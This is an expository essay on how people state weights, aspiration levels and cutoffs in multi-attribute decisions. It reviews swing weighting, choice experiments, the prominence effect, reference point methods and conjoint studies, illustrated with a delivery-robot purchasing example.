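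The last column shows a correction called the best-worst tradeoff, which finds the weights that come closest to fitting both sets of answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that it reduces the bias. But nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the experiment can't show that this compromise is closer to them. With only three attributes, the lowest weight must also equal the one from the least-important yardstick, so the correction can't balance the two answers for that weight.

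I'm also not convinced that anchoring is the only possible cause. In the averages, the top attribute counts about 2.2 times as much as the middle one, which counts about 2.9 times as much as the bottom one. The top attribute should therefore count about 6.2 times as much as the bottom one, but when people compared the two directly, the figure was between 4.4 and 4.8. People would produce this gap if they stopped adjusting too early or if they were reluctant to state large ratios.

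### Splitting attributes and spreading points

That reluctance would pull weights toward equality, and several other findings suggest the same pull. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that splitting an attribute into parts raises its total weight. Suppose an analyst replaces "collisions" on the manager's list with collisions with people, collisions with pets and collisions with parked cars. Nothing about the robots has changed, so the three parts should share the points that collisions had before. But if the manager gives every item on the list about the same number of points, collisions go from half the total weight to three quarters, and the implied rate rises from 4 minutes per collision to 12 because the analyst split the attribute.

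This may be partly because some people use the numbers mostly to record an order. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) had 407 people, mostly students, compare three jobs they were interested in. Each person chose between two and five attributes and weighted them with five methods. In swing weighting, 62% used only multiples of ten. The average ratio between a person's largest and smallest swing weights grew from 2.3 with two attributes to 3.5 with five, but the ratio between the top two attributes did not depend on how many others there were. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that a person writes 100 and 80 for two attributes, and adds a 50 for a third.

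This is especially visible in one of the five methods, the analytic hierarchy process. People compare two attributes by choosing a phrase such as "strongly more important", which the analyst converts to a ratio. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen randomly varied the conversion, so that "very strongly more important" meant a ratio of 7 for some participants and 4 for others. Participants saw the numbers, but the two groups used each phrase about equally often. As a result, the average ratio between the top two attributes was about 3.8 with the standard conversion and 2.3 with the alternative. The other four methods gave averages between 1.2 and 1.8.

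A person who considers salary "very strongly" more important than location may have a firm opinion but no particular ratio in mind. The analyst still needs a ratio and gets it from the method. Participants didn't seem to notice, since they rated the final scores for their three jobs as reflecting their opinions about equally well whichever method was used.

### Points compared with choices

A discrete choice experiment infers weights from people's choices instead of asking for numbers. Respondents repeatedly pick one of two or more hypothetical products, with different combinations of features each time. A statistical model estimates the weights that best explain their choices. Two research teams compared this method with swing weighting by giving the same patients both tasks.

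Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, surveyed 459 Dutch adults with diabetes about blood sugar monitors that differed in seven attributes, including monthly cost, precision and whether they had an alarm. Cost ranked first and precision second in both the discrete choice experiment and swing weighting. But cost had 14.9 times the weight of the least important attribute in the choice experiment, and only 1.4 times in swing weighting.

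Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, surveyed 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium about treatments. In both countries and with both methods, the chance of surviving five years ranked first and the risk of extreme tiredness second. The order of the other three attributes (skin problems, hair loss and how patients receive the treatment) depended on the method. Survival received 59% to 63% of the total weight in the choice experiment but 31% to 33% in swing weighting.

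To make these differences concrete, the table converts the published averages to rates of exchange. It assumes that each euro counts as much as any other euro, and each percentage point of survival as much as any other point.

| | Swing weighting | Choice experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight on cost (diabetes) | 17% | 53% |
| Monthly cost that an alarm is worth | €159 | €19 |
| Share of weight on survival (lung cancer, Italy) | 33% | 63% |
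| Chance of survival worth giving up to avoid complete hair loss | 13 percentage points | 4 percentage points |

A hospital that relied on the swing weights might choose a treatment that spares patients' hair but lowers their chance of survival by ten points, even though the same patients' choices imply that they would strongly object.

Swing weighting may make people's weights too equal. Respondents in both studies could give every improvement up to 100 points, so giving more to one attribute didn't leave less for another. More than 55% of the diabetes patients gave at least two attributes the same number of points. Veldwijk and colleagues later asked 14 of their Italian patients to divide a fixed 100 points instead, and the results were closer to those of the choice experiment. However, 14 people are too few to settle the question, and Whichello and colleagues point out that earlier research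 found fixed budgets of points less reliable.

The diabetes study is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. Whichello and colleagues checked the result by ignoring the points and using a standard formula to convert each person's ranking into weights. The formula gives everyone's top attribute a weight of 37% and their bottom attribute 2%, an 18-fold difference. The highest and lowest average weights still differed by a factor of only 1.5. They took this as a sign that even weights are a feature of swing weighting. But no individual had even weights under this formula, so the averages could only be even if people ranked the attributes in very different orders. The averages from the points may hide the same disagreement.

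The lung cancer study doesn't have this problem, because a large majority of patients ranked survival first. The top attribute automatically received 100 points, so for survival to have a third of the total weight, the other four must have averaged about 50. To match the choice experiment, they would have had to average about 15. The instructions explained that 50 points meant "half as important", but some patients may not have realised that giving an improvement in hair loss 50 points makes two such improvements worth as much as raising their chance of survival from 10% to 40%.

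The patients didn't find swing weighting simpler, although its advocates have long recommended it as the simpler task. In the diabetes study, they rated the choice experiment easier to understand (4.71 versus 3.85 on a six-point scale) and easier to answer. More of them dropped out during swing weighting (165) than during the choice experiment (101). The lung cancer patients found both tasks about equally easy. Both studies used online surveys, whereas swing weighting was designed for an interview with a trained analyst who can explain what 50 points would mean.

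Whichello and colleagues call the choice experiment more informative because it separates the attributes more clearly. However, a method can separate the attributes clearly and still get their weights wrong. In the diabetes study, every choice listed precision first and cost last, while the swing-weighting task listed the attributes in random order. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have skipped the attributes in the middle. Precision and cost also had the highest weights in the choice experiment, although cost ranked first in swing weighting too. Neither study tested which method's weights better predicted what patients would later buy or accept.

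### The prominence effect

The prominence effect is another, more general reason to doubt that choices reveal the true weights. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) developed this idea, which is that the more important attribute counts for more when people choose between two options than when they match them, as in the tradeoff procedure. The usual explanation is that people want to be able to justify a choice, and "it was safer" is easier to defend than a calculation.

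Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues tested the prominence effect with 1,217 Swedish adults and a group of international experts on health-care priorities (*The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, 2022). In one problem, 1,000 cancer patients need treatment. One treatment costs 1 million kronor per patient and kills 1% of patients immediately. The other is identical except that it kills nobody, and its cost is left blank. Participants filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive.

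Suppose someone wrote 1.2 million kronor. The safer treatment would then cost an extra 200 million kronor for 1,000 patients and prevent 10 deaths, so this person has priced a prevented death at 20 million kronor. Later in the survey, participants saw both treatments again with their own figure filled in and had to choose one. If they had meant what they wrote, they should have had no preference, but 90% chose the safer treatment. In a second problem, where the risk was a 2% chance of paralysis, 94% did. The experts were only slightly more consistent, with 81% and 86% choosing the safer treatment.

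These percentages show that the lean toward safety is very common, but not how strong it is. A person who finds two treatments equal still has to pick one, and picking the safer one is a reasonable way to break the tie. Someone who does this would choose the safer treatment at 1.2 million kronor and might reject it at 1.21 million. To measure how strong the lean is, researchers would need to raise the price until people switched.

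Matching may also be the less accurate of the two methods. Participants could see the figure of 1 million when they filled in the blank. If they worked upward from it and stopped too early, as Sun and colleagues' account of anchoring would predict, the safer treatment cost less than they thought it was worth, so choosing it made sense.

Many participants had trouble with the matching question. The main analysis excluded anyone who gave the safer treatment a cost no higher than the riskier one's. In the cancer problem, 660 of the 1,217 Swedish adults remained. Some of those excluded may have misread the question, and others may have objected to trading lives for money. The 90% therefore describes only people who were able and willing to state a sensible tradeoff.

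For the robot manager, the prominence effect would mean that she says a collision is worth 4 minutes when matching, then refuses a robot that is 5 minutes faster but has one more collision. The patients' answers resemble this pattern, since the top attribute had much more weight in choices than in points, although swing weighting isn't quite the same as matching. A company that wants her to be happy with her purchase might prefer the rate from her choices. If it wants her to treat similar risks alike across many purchases, the rate from matching may serve it better, because a choice lets her avoid thinking about how much safety she is buying.

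### When different weights pick the same option

Decision analysts have a reply to all this. People use weights to choose something, and additive models often choose the same thing under quite different weights. Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, provide the classic evidence. Seventy people judged hypothetical college applicants by two test scores, school grades and extracurricular activities. The researchers obtained weights in five ways:

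- a regression on each person's overall ratings of 10 or 15 applicants
- the tradeoff procedure
- pairwise comparisons of the attributes, as in the analytic hierarchy process
- dividing 100 points among the attributes
- equal weights for everyone

They then used each set of weights to predict which applicant the person would prefer in 20 new pairs. The weights differed systematically between methods, but on average the first four methods predicted about equally well, so moderate errors in the weights did little harm. Equal weights, which ignore people's priorities altogether, did clearly worse. The pull toward equality can therefore make predictions worse. The participants also tended to trust a method less the more difficult they found it, even though the difficult methods predicted no worse on average.

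The results for the students comparing jobs are less reassuring. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of the students and gave the same complete ranking for 56%. This is far more agreement than chance would produce, but even with only three jobs to compare, the recommended job depended on the method for nearly a third of the students.

Whether a disagreement about weights matters depends on the options. Suppose one robot takes 30 minutes and has 1 collision, and another takes 24 minutes and has 2. The manager should buy the faster one only if avoiding a collision is worth less than 6 minutes to her. If two methods of asking put that value at 7 and 12 minutes, she should buy the slower robot either way, but if they put it at 5 and 7, her choice depends on the method, even though the estimates are closer. If one robot is both faster and safer than every other, she should choose it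 whatever positive weights she gives to time and collisions.

The reply is therefore strongest when good options tend to be good on every attribute, and weaker when improving one attribute means giving up some of another. Sun and colleagues tested the harder case with sets of five apartments in which no apartment was at least as good as another on every attribute. They ranked each set twice for each participant, once with the weights from each yardstick. The average rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. Five apartments form ten pairs, so switching the yardstick reversed the order of about one and a half pairs on average. If the options are also close together, as they are along the delivery robot's frontier, even a small change in the weight changes which one is selected.

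Averaging across people makes weighting techniques appear to agree more than they do for an individual. In *Does technique matter*, van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014) had 60 students each use two techniques to weight 14 criteria for funding medical treatments. Weights averaged across everyone who used the same pair of techniques had correlations of 0.71 to 0.97 between the two techniques. Within individuals, the average correlations were only 0.43 to 0.66, and a typical criterion moved six to eight places in a person's ranking when the technique changed. Averaging had largely cancelled out individual errors, which can help a committee but not a manager who sets a weight alone.

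She can, however, answer more than one question. Keeney lists common mistakes and gives advice on avoiding them. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method and asking more questions than the calculation needs. With three attributes, for example, two tradeoff questions are enough to calculate the weights, and a third shows whether the answers are consistent. In their experiment, answers to tradeoff questions became less consistent as the number of attributes increased. The checks are therefore more useful when there are more attributes, but they are also more tiring.

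Consistency alone is a poor sign of quality, though. In the same experiment, 36 of 373 people gave perfectly consistent answers to the tradeoff questions, and all 36 had said that every attribute was equally important. Averaging repeated answers reduces random error, because answers that are too high and too low partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove a bias that shifts every answer in the same direction. If the manager overrates noise whenever she works down from 100 points, averaging ten of her answers will give a stable weight that is still too high.

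Combining questions that are likely to go wrong in opposite directions helps more, and the best-worst tradeoff is based on this idea. The manager could match two robots and then choose between several pairs. If matching gives 4 minutes per collision and her choices imply 8, the analyst can keep both figures and check which robot is best under each. If it's the same robot, she can buy it without deciding which figure is right. If one figure favors the 24-minute robot and the other favors the 30-minute one, the analyst can ask her whether saving 6 minutes per delivery is worth one more collision per 1,000.

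## How do people set aspiration levels and cutoffs?

Every method so far has made the manager compare delivery times with collisions, which she might prefer not to do. She could instead decide that a robot is good enough if it delivers within 30 minutes and has no more than 4 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, then buy the first one that qualifies. Each number is an aspiration level if she hopes to reach it and may revise it, or a cutoff if she says she would reject any robot that misses it. She can state either kind without weighing one attribute against the other, but the numbers often come from the options she has already seen.

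### Searching until something is good enough

People seldom know all their options, so they examine them one after another and take the first that meets their aspiration level. Herbert Simon described this way of choosing in 1955, and it became known as satisficing. The aspiration level rises if good options are easy to find and falls if the search drags on. *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support* (Ogryczak and Lahoda, 1992) adds that once people have met the level for one outcome, they turn their attention to another.

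Caplin, Dean and Martin tested the idea in a 2011 laboratory experiment. Participants chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written as a string of additions and subtractions that took effort to work out. Most people searched one option at a time and stopped when they found an amount above a certain level. That level shifted with the number of options and the difficulty of the sums. Everyone presumably wanted as much money as possible, so the shifts reflect how people responded to the search rather than differences in their values.

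When someone asks the manager for a cutoff, her answer may depend on the first robots she sees. If the first five take 50 minutes, she may call 40 minutes good enough, and if they take 25, she may insist on 20. Her tradeoff between minutes and collisions could be the same in both cases.

Satisficing can also miss an improvement. If two robots meet both her levels, she buys whichever she sees first, even if the other is faster and safer. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, notes that people who reach a level may learn to raise it, but usually only for later decisions. He attributes this to laziness, but keeping the current level can also be sensible, since inspecting another robot might cost more than a better one would save.

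### Coming close, or doing better

Wierzbicki developed a method that keeps aspiration levels but doesn't stop searching once they are met. *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* starts from the premise that busy decision makers do not think in weights. Wierzbicki gives the example of his own shopping, where he knows he needs milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for his son, and might add a toy and a gardening tool if he has enough money. A companion paper, *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions* (1979), refers to "strong evidence" that people think in terms of goals. The shopping trip is only an anecdote, though, and an easy case, because bread and a shirt hardly compete with each other, unlike speed and safety.

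In the reference point method, a person names a desired level for each objective and a computer looks for the option that does best relative to those levels. Wierzbicki calls the measure it maximises an achievement function. In its simplest form, for objectives where more is better, it is

$$\sigma(q, \bar q) = \min_i \,(q_i - \bar q_i) + \varepsilon \sum_i (q_i - \bar q_i).$$

Here $q_i$ is an option's result on objective $i$, and $\bar q_i$ is the level the person asked for. The first term is the result on the objective that does worst relative to its level, so maximising it raises the weakest result. Because $\varepsilon$ is very small, the second term mainly breaks ties.

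The objectives need comparable units. For the delivery robot with the frontier $40\sqrt{c}$, we can divide reward by its range of 160 points and collisions by their range of 16, and count fewer collisions as better. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, the computer then picks the point on the frontier where reward and collisions both miss their aspiration levels, or both beat them, by the same fraction of their ranges.

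| Levels the manager asks for | What the computer proposes | Price per collision at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 120 points, 4 collisions | 98.9 points, 6.1 collisions | 8.1 points |
| 80 points, 4 collisions | 80 points, 4 collisions | 10 points |
| 60 points, 4 collisions | 69.7 points, 3.0 collisions | 11.5 points |

In the first row, no robot can reach her levels, and both objectives fall short by 13% of their range. In the second, her levels lie exactly on the frontier. In the third, a robot can do better than her levels on both objectives. The method departs from Simon here, because a satisficer could stop at 60 points and 4 collisions, while the computer improves both. Wierzbicki compares it to a perfect staff that keeps working after meeting the boss's target, where a satisficing staff would stop.

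Goal programming, an older technique that puts satisficing into mathematical form, stops improving an objective once it reaches its target. Ogryczak and Lahoda give an example with two objectives to minimise. The best attainable combinations lie on the line from (1, 2) to (2, 1), and the person asks for 0 and 3. Goal programming can return (1, 3). If the numbers were hours of delay and collisions, that result would allow a third collision without reducing the delay, because three was the stated level. The reference point method returns (1, 2). Both points miss the first level by 1, so the first term of the achievement function is the same for both, but the second term favours the point with fewer collisions.

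The problem of ranges also affects this method. If the analyst divides collisions by 8 instead of 16, the proposal in the first row changes from 6.1 collisions to 5.4. Wierzbicki maintains that choosing a reasonable scale is not the same as choosing a tradeoff, and he has a point as long as the manager keeps revising her levels until she likes the result. But if she accepts the first proposal, she also accepts the analyst's scale.

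Later versions ask for two levels per objective. The aspiration level would be good to reach, and the reservation level is one the outcome should reach if at all possible. Each objective's score rises from 0 at the reservation level to 1 at the aspiration level. Suppose the manager's reservation and aspiration levels are 60 and 120 points for reward, and 8 and 2 collisions for safety. Losing 10 points then lowers the reward score as much as one extra collision lowers the safety score. The gaps between her levels determine how the computer divides the shortfall, even though she never stated a weight. On the frontier, it would choose about 5 collisions and 90 points.

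*Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (Dujardin and Chadès, 2016) applies aspiration levels to a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that reinforcement learning uses. In its example, sea otters and northern abalone are both endangered, and the otters eat the abalone. Each year for 20 years, managers choose one of four actions, such as introducing otters or enforcing rules against poaching. The managers state a desired value for each species, and a linear program calculates a policy. The calculation relies on known transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks, but the desired values play the same role for such an agent.

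### Showing people how demanding a level is

A manager who asks for 120 points and 4 collisions may not know that this combination is impossible. *An Aspiration-Level Interactive Model for Multiple Criteria Decision Making* (Lotfi, Stewart and Zionts, 1992) presents a program for choosing one item from a list that shows users whether their levels are achievable as they set them.

The program starts every level at the median of the available options. Beside each level, it shows the share of options that are at least as good, the next better and next worse values on the list, and the best and worst values. It also shows the share of options that meet all the levels at once and the option nearest to the levels, which is always one that no other option beats on every criterion. The whole display updates when a level is changed.

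Lotfi and colleagues distinguish three levels for each objective. The "must" level is a hard threshold, and the "want" level is an aspiration that the user may compromise on. Improvement beyond the "ignore" level brings no more satisfaction. For example, a manager might refuse any robot with more than 10 collisions, hope for 4, and stop caring below 1.

To find the nearest option, the program turns the levels into weights. The weight on an objective is the distance from its worst value to the user's level, divided by the distance from its worst value to its best. If collisions range from 10 to 0, a level of 5 gives a weight of 0.5 and a level of 2 gives 0.8. (These weights need not add up to 1.) The program therefore gives safety more weight when the user asks for more of it. That is often a reasonable guess at the user's priorities, but someone might ask for very few collisions because safe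 robots are plentiful.

The researchers tried the aspiration-level program on 49 MBA students and analysed the results of 47. The students chose a washing machine from a list of 33 and a personal computer from a list of 124. They also used a weight-based program, and at the end they could pick any item from a printed list. With the aspiration-level program, they took an average of about 16 minutes per problem, with individual times ranging from 2 to 45 minutes.

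For 61 of the 124 computers, some other computer was at least as good on every listed attribute and better on at least one. One student chose one of these inferior machines with the aspiration-level program, while ten did so in their final choice from the printed list. This looks like a clear success for the program, although some of the ten may have had reasons that the list left out. The student who chose an inferior machine with the program picked an IBM, presumably for the name. Wierzbicki similarly notes that a decision can look inefficient in a model because the model omits aesthetic or political concerns.

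The final choices are also a rough test of whether people endorse the options their levels lead to. When choosing washing machines, 26 of the 47 students made a final choice that matched the program's result, and 27 did when choosing computers. The rest had apparently found an option they preferred, although they had been free to adjust their levels as often as they liked. The final computers cost on average only \$116 more than those chosen with the program, but individual changes were large, as with the weighting techniques (the standard deviation of the difference was \$1,186).

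### What moves a stated level

The options people see influence the levels they set through how the attributes are related, as well as through each attribute's range. Suppose 32 robots are for sale, and the manager sets both her levels at the median, so that 16 robots are fast enough and 16 are safe enough. If speed and safety are unrelated, about 8 robots meet both levels. All 16 fast robots do if they are also the safe ones, but there may be none if the fast robots are the dangerous ones. She can't tell how many robots meet both levels by looking at each attribute separately, so Lotfi and colleagues also display the share of options that meet all the levels at once.

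A careful person would therefore relax her cutoffs when attributes conflict and could tighten them when good qualities occur together. Huber and Klein reported in 1991 that people adapt their cutoffs to the correlation between attributes. This helps when someone is shopping from a known list, but it makes the cutoff a poor guide for another list, where the correlation may differ.

Anchoring may also matter, since a program that starts at the median could pull everyone's levels toward the middle. Lotfi and colleagues compared the standard deviation of the students' chosen items with that of the items on the list. The ratio ranged from 0.50 for the washing machines' water consumption to 1.40 for the computers' storage. They concluded that the students had taken an active part rather than staying near the starting point.

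That shows that not everyone left the levels alone, but the starting levels may still have had a weaker pull. People can differ widely and still center on a point too close to the median. Detecting this would take a second group that started from stricter or looser levels, and the experiment had none. The results also include only the items students chose, not the levels they set along the way.

One of Wierzbicki's early procedures limits how a person may revise the levels, so that the process converges. As a result, the first levels a person sets usually put part of the frontier out of reach. He calls this a weakness but also a strength, because it keeps attention on the region of interest, and he recommends letting people explore freely beforehand. A manager who skips the exploration and starts with "no more than 1 collision" might never see a robot with 4 collisions that she would have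 preferred.

People also commonly base aspiration levels and cutoffs on past performance. Wierzbicki suggests that analysts in economic planning could derive reference levels from past consumption and investment. The resulting figures are realistic, but they also tie the target to the status quo. If last year's robots had 12 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, a limit of 10 sounds strict, even when this year's robots could easily manage 4.

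People may also pick a level because it is a round number. Lotfi and colleagues' program prevents this by accepting only values that occur on the list. Rounding often makes no difference on a short list, because limits of 4 and 5 select the same robot unless another robot falls between them. On a continuous frontier, any change to the limit changes the choice. For example, rounding the delivery robot's limit up from 4 collisions to 5 lowers the implied weight of a collision from 10 points to 8.9.

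### Is a level easier to judge than a weight?

The Russian decision theorist Oleg Larichev broke elicitation methods into elementary operations and rated each for difficulty. In *New Directions in Multicriteria Decision Making Research* (1987), he calls an operation complex if psychological research shows that people performing it often contradict themselves or fall back on shortcuts, such as ignoring some of the criteria. An operation is admissible if it is routine, or if people can perform it with few contradictions and without such shortcuts. If no one has studied an operation directly, he labels it uncertain and makes a preliminary guess by analogy.

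He rates assigning weights to criteria as complex, and concludes that the weighted sum is invalid from this point of view. He gives the same rating to the alternatives to direct weighting. These include finding how large a change on one criterion matches a given change on another, which the tradeoff procedure requires, and even picking the better of two options that differ on several criteria.

Larichev lists assigning a satisfactory value on a single criterion as a separate operation. This is the rating that would help most here, but it is missing from the digitised copy of his table. Moshkovich, Mechitov and Olson, in *Verbal Decision Analysis*, a later chapter by researchers in the same tradition, report that the full analysis covered 23 operations. The ones they list as admissible on the basis of known research are:

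- ranking criteria by importance
- comparing values qualitatively, on one criterion or across two
- judging probabilities qualitatively

The chapter does not list setting a satisfactory level among the admissible operations. It predicts that some further operations will prove admissible but does not name them. Larichev's work therefore supports the claim that weights are hard to state, but it does not establish that levels are easy to state. The chapter's general finding is that people handle qualitative comparisons much better than quantitative ones, and "no more than 4 collisions" is a quantitative answer, even though it concerns only one attribute.

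Larichev also describes people who adopted constraints because a task had become too hard. When they had to sort options into as many as four classes instead of two, they simplified their strategies and began to treat some criteria as constraints, which he considers "quite primitive". A person may therefore use a cutoff because the decision is overwhelming and she would rather drop a comparison than make it. The fact that a cutoff takes less effort is not evidence that it expresses what she wants.

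### The tradeoff inside a cutoff

Keeney's argument about radiation limits also applies to the robot manager. If she fixes a cutoff before she knows the alternatives, she commits herself to a value tradeoff that she hasn't examined. Suppose she rules out anything above 4 collisions, and the best remaining robot earns 80 points. An engineer then designs one with 4.2 collisions that earns 100. Enforcing the cutoff means giving up 20 points to avoid 0.2 collisions, which implies that avoiding one collision is worth at least 100 points, although she believes it is worth 10.

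She may never find out, because an engineer who knows about the cutoff has no reason to show her the design, or even to finish it. *Using Values in Operations Research* argues that values should guide all the work on a problem, including creating better alternatives. An early cutoff works against this, because the engineer learns which designs to abandon but not how much a small excess would matter.

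Supporters of aspiration levels reply that the levels are a starting point. In Wierzbicki's procedure, the analyst reports the best outcome available for the requested levels and asks whether the decision maker accepts it or wants to change the levels. The levels act as soft constraints, so the analyst can propose a robot with 4.2 collisions to someone who asked for 4. Once the decision maker accepts an outcome, the analyst can calculate the weights it implies and show them to her.

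Wierzbicki criticizes fixed constraints. Linear models of an economy tend to produce extreme plans, which he caricatures as investing the whole national product for two years and then consuming it all for three. Analysts often prevent this by requiring a minimum of investment and consumption every year. But if they set the minimums too high, no plan satisfies them and the model returns nothing. If planners specify a reference point instead, the model returns the nearest plan it can find, and they can see which of their wishes they have to compromise on.

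I think this reply works for levels that people do revise. It fails for a cutoff that removes options before anyone sees them, and it is weak for a level already written into a contract or announced in public. It also depends on the decision maker noticing a poor result. Wierzbicki reports that people in experiments accept a proposal very soon, and he thinks that investigating whether the accepted outcome maximises their utility would "only confuse the issue". Quick acceptance might mean that the levels led people to a good outcome, or that they stopped looking once they found one that was good enough, as Simon would predict.

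Dujardin and Chadès say that the question behind a value tradeoff, as Keeney defines it, in general has no answer. If they are right, there is no point in asking the manager for a rate of exchange between points and collisions. But she still has to weigh one against the other when she revises an aspiration level. Suppose she asks for 120 points and 4 collisions, and the computer proposes 98.9 points and 6.1 collisions. She lowers her reward level to 90 and gets 84.9 points and 4.5 collisions. To choose between the two proposals, she has to decide whether avoiding 1.6 collisions is worth 14 points. Having two specific robots to compare probably helps, but Larichev rates comparing options that differ on several criteria as complex.

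## Do people stand by the cutoffs they state?

A manager who rules out every robot with more than 4 collisions per 1,000 deliveries is predicting that she would turn down a very fast robot with 5. Market researchers can test such predictions by asking people which features they would never accept, then having them choose among products, some of which have those features. In surveys, many people pick a product that breaks their own cutoff. When one group of researchers pointed this out, participants stood by more than half of those choices. The limited evidence from real decisions shows people keeping to their cutoffs much more closely.

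### Asking what is unacceptable

Asking buyers about cutoffs can shorten a market research survey. Conjoint analysis estimates what each feature of a product is worth to a buyer, and it needs more questions as the number of features grows. A feature that the buyer rules out at the start needs no further questions. *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (Green and Srinivasan, 1990) describes commercial programs that remove whatever a person calls "totally unacceptable" before the tradeoff questions begin. These programs assume that people discard products with unacceptable features before they compare the rest.

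Klein in 1986 and Green, Krieger and Bansal in 1988 tested whether people reject every option that contains something they have called unacceptable. According to Green and Srinivasan, a significant fraction of the people in both studies did not. These people treated the feature as a serious drawback that other advantages could outweigh.

Surprisingly, this hardly affected the forecasts. Excluding every option with an unacceptable feature predicted about the same percentage of people's first choices correctly as just giving that feature the lowest score on its attribute. The two rules predict different first choices only if an option with an unacceptable feature would come first without the exclusion, which is probably rare when people really dislike the feature. It is more common when the best options lie just beyond the cutoff, like the engineer's robot with 4.2 collisions.

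Mehta, Moore and Pavia (1992), in *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, found that giving an unacceptable feature a low score predicted people's choices better than eliminating every option that had it. They used Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a computerised interview in which each question depends on the previous answers.

Other evidence suggests that people do stand by their cutoffs. Srinivasan asked 54 MBA students which features would make them reject a job however attractive the rest of the offer was. Several months later, none had accepted a job with a feature they had said they would reject. In a coffee study by Bucklin and Srinivasan, less than 1% of the volume went to brands people had called totally unacceptable.

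These results are encouraging, but they don't show how often people were tempted to break their cutoffs. A student who refuses to work in a certain city may never apply there, so never has to turn down a wonderful offer. A coffee drinker who can't stand one brand can easily buy another. There were also only 54 students. If each had a one in twenty chance of breaking their own rule, a group that size would still contain no violators about 6% of the time.

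The wording of the question may matter too. In CASEMAP, a telephone interview based on Srinivasan's method, when someone calls a feature unacceptable, the interviewer immediately asks whether they would never buy a product with that feature, even if it were the best in every other way. Green and Srinivasan recommend this kind of wording for anyone who wants to treat the answer as a sure rejection. They also advise first showing respondents the full range of every attribute, so that respondents know what they might be giving up.

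People may have kept to their cutoffs in Srinivasan's studies because the questions were stricter, because the stakes were real or because they had little temptation to break them. Isolating the effect of the stakes requires varying them directly. In *Does attribute cut-off elicitation affect choice consistency?*, Moser and Raffaelli (2014) designed a study to compare the cutoffs people state, and how often they break them, in hypothetical and real-money choices.

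### Putting a price on a broken cutoff

Swait built a model for people who treat their cutoffs as serious but not absolute. Respondents state their cutoffs and then choose among products, and the analyst uses the choices to estimate how much value a product loses by breaking each cutoff. In slightly different notation from his, the value of option $i$ is

$$V_i = \sum_k \Big[ \beta_k x_{ik} - w_k \max(0,\, L_k - x_{ik}) - v_k \max(0,\, x_{ik} - U_k) \Big].$$

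Here $x_{ik}$ is the option's level on attribute $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the ordinary value of one more unit. The person's lowest and highest acceptable levels are $L_k$ and $U_k$. The two $\max$ terms measure how far the option falls outside those limits and are zero if it is within them. The penalties $w_k$ and $v_k$ are the extra loss per unit of violation. For an attribute without units, such as country of origin, the penalty for breaking the cutoff is a fixed amount.

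Suppose the robot manager considers each collision as bad as 4 extra minutes, and each collision beyond a cutoff of 4 as bad as an additional 10 minutes on top of that. We can then express each robot's drawbacks as a total in minutes, where lower is better.

| Robot | Delivery time | Collisions | Total without a cutoff | Total with a soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 minutes | 4 | 56 | 56 |
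| B | 30 minutes | 5 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 24 minutes | 5 | 44 | 54 |

With a hard cutoff, she can only buy A. With the soft one, she prefers A to B, but she prefers C to A because C is fast enough to make up for the penalty. The soft cutoff still affects her decisions, since without it she would also prefer B to A, but someone who saw her buy C might conclude that she had ignored it.

If the penalty is zero, the cutoff doesn't affect her choices, and if it is very large, the cutoff works like a hard one. The analyst can estimate the penalty from the choices instead of assuming either extreme. Swait tested the model on choices of rental cars, and it fitted them better than a model in which people first discard options and then compare the rest.

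### Gorilla treks and olive groves

Bush, Hanley and Colombo (2009), in *Should all choices count?*, surveyed 419 tourists visiting Rwanda to see mountain gorillas. Nine times, each tourist chose one of two treks or neither. The treks differed in group size, length, the chance of seeing other wildlife, the share of revenue that went to local communities, and price, which was \$25 to \$200 above the existing permit fee of \$375. The tourists also stated cutoffs for everything except wildlife. Half did so before making their choices and half afterwards.

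| Cutoff | People who broke it, cutoff stated before choosing | People who broke it, cutoff stated after choosing | Share of all tourists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price | 87 | 107 | 46% |
| Lowest share for local communities | 98 | 92 | 45% |
| Longest trek | 47 | 35 | 20% |
| Shortest trek | 40 | 39 | 19% |
| Largest group | 41 | 35 | 18% |

The table counts people who broke a cutoff at least once in nine choices, so the share of choices that broke a cutoff was lower. The setting also made the price cutoff hard to keep. Most of these people had travelled to Rwanda mainly for the gorillas, and nobody declined both treks in any choice. Every trek cost at least \$25 extra, so anyone who had said they would pay no increase had to either break that cutoff or decline both treks.

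Bush and colleagues put the share of such people at a third, but this figure is doubtful. They list a third of tourists with a maximum of zero and about a ninth with a maximum at each of the six price increases. These frequencies look like a count of the prices on the choice cards, with "neither" counted as zero. They would also give an average maximum of \$67, but the reported average is about \$95.

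The researchers then treated large violations as mistakes, changing the answer to "no trip" whenever someone chose a trek whose price increase was at least 75% above their stated maximum. Before the change, a higher price seemed to make a trek more attractive, and going over the stated maximum had no clear effect. Afterwards, a higher price made a trek less attractive, and the penalty for each dollar over the maximum was about ten times the ordinary effect of a dollar. Accounting for this penalty lowered the estimated value of having one fewer person in the group by about three quarters.

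Much of this result comes from the editing, because choices were rewritten to respect the limit. The 75% rule is also stricter than it sounds, because it applies to the increase rather than the whole fee. Someone who agreed to pay up to \$50 extra and then chose a trek for \$100 extra had doubled their maximum increase, although the total price was only 12% higher.

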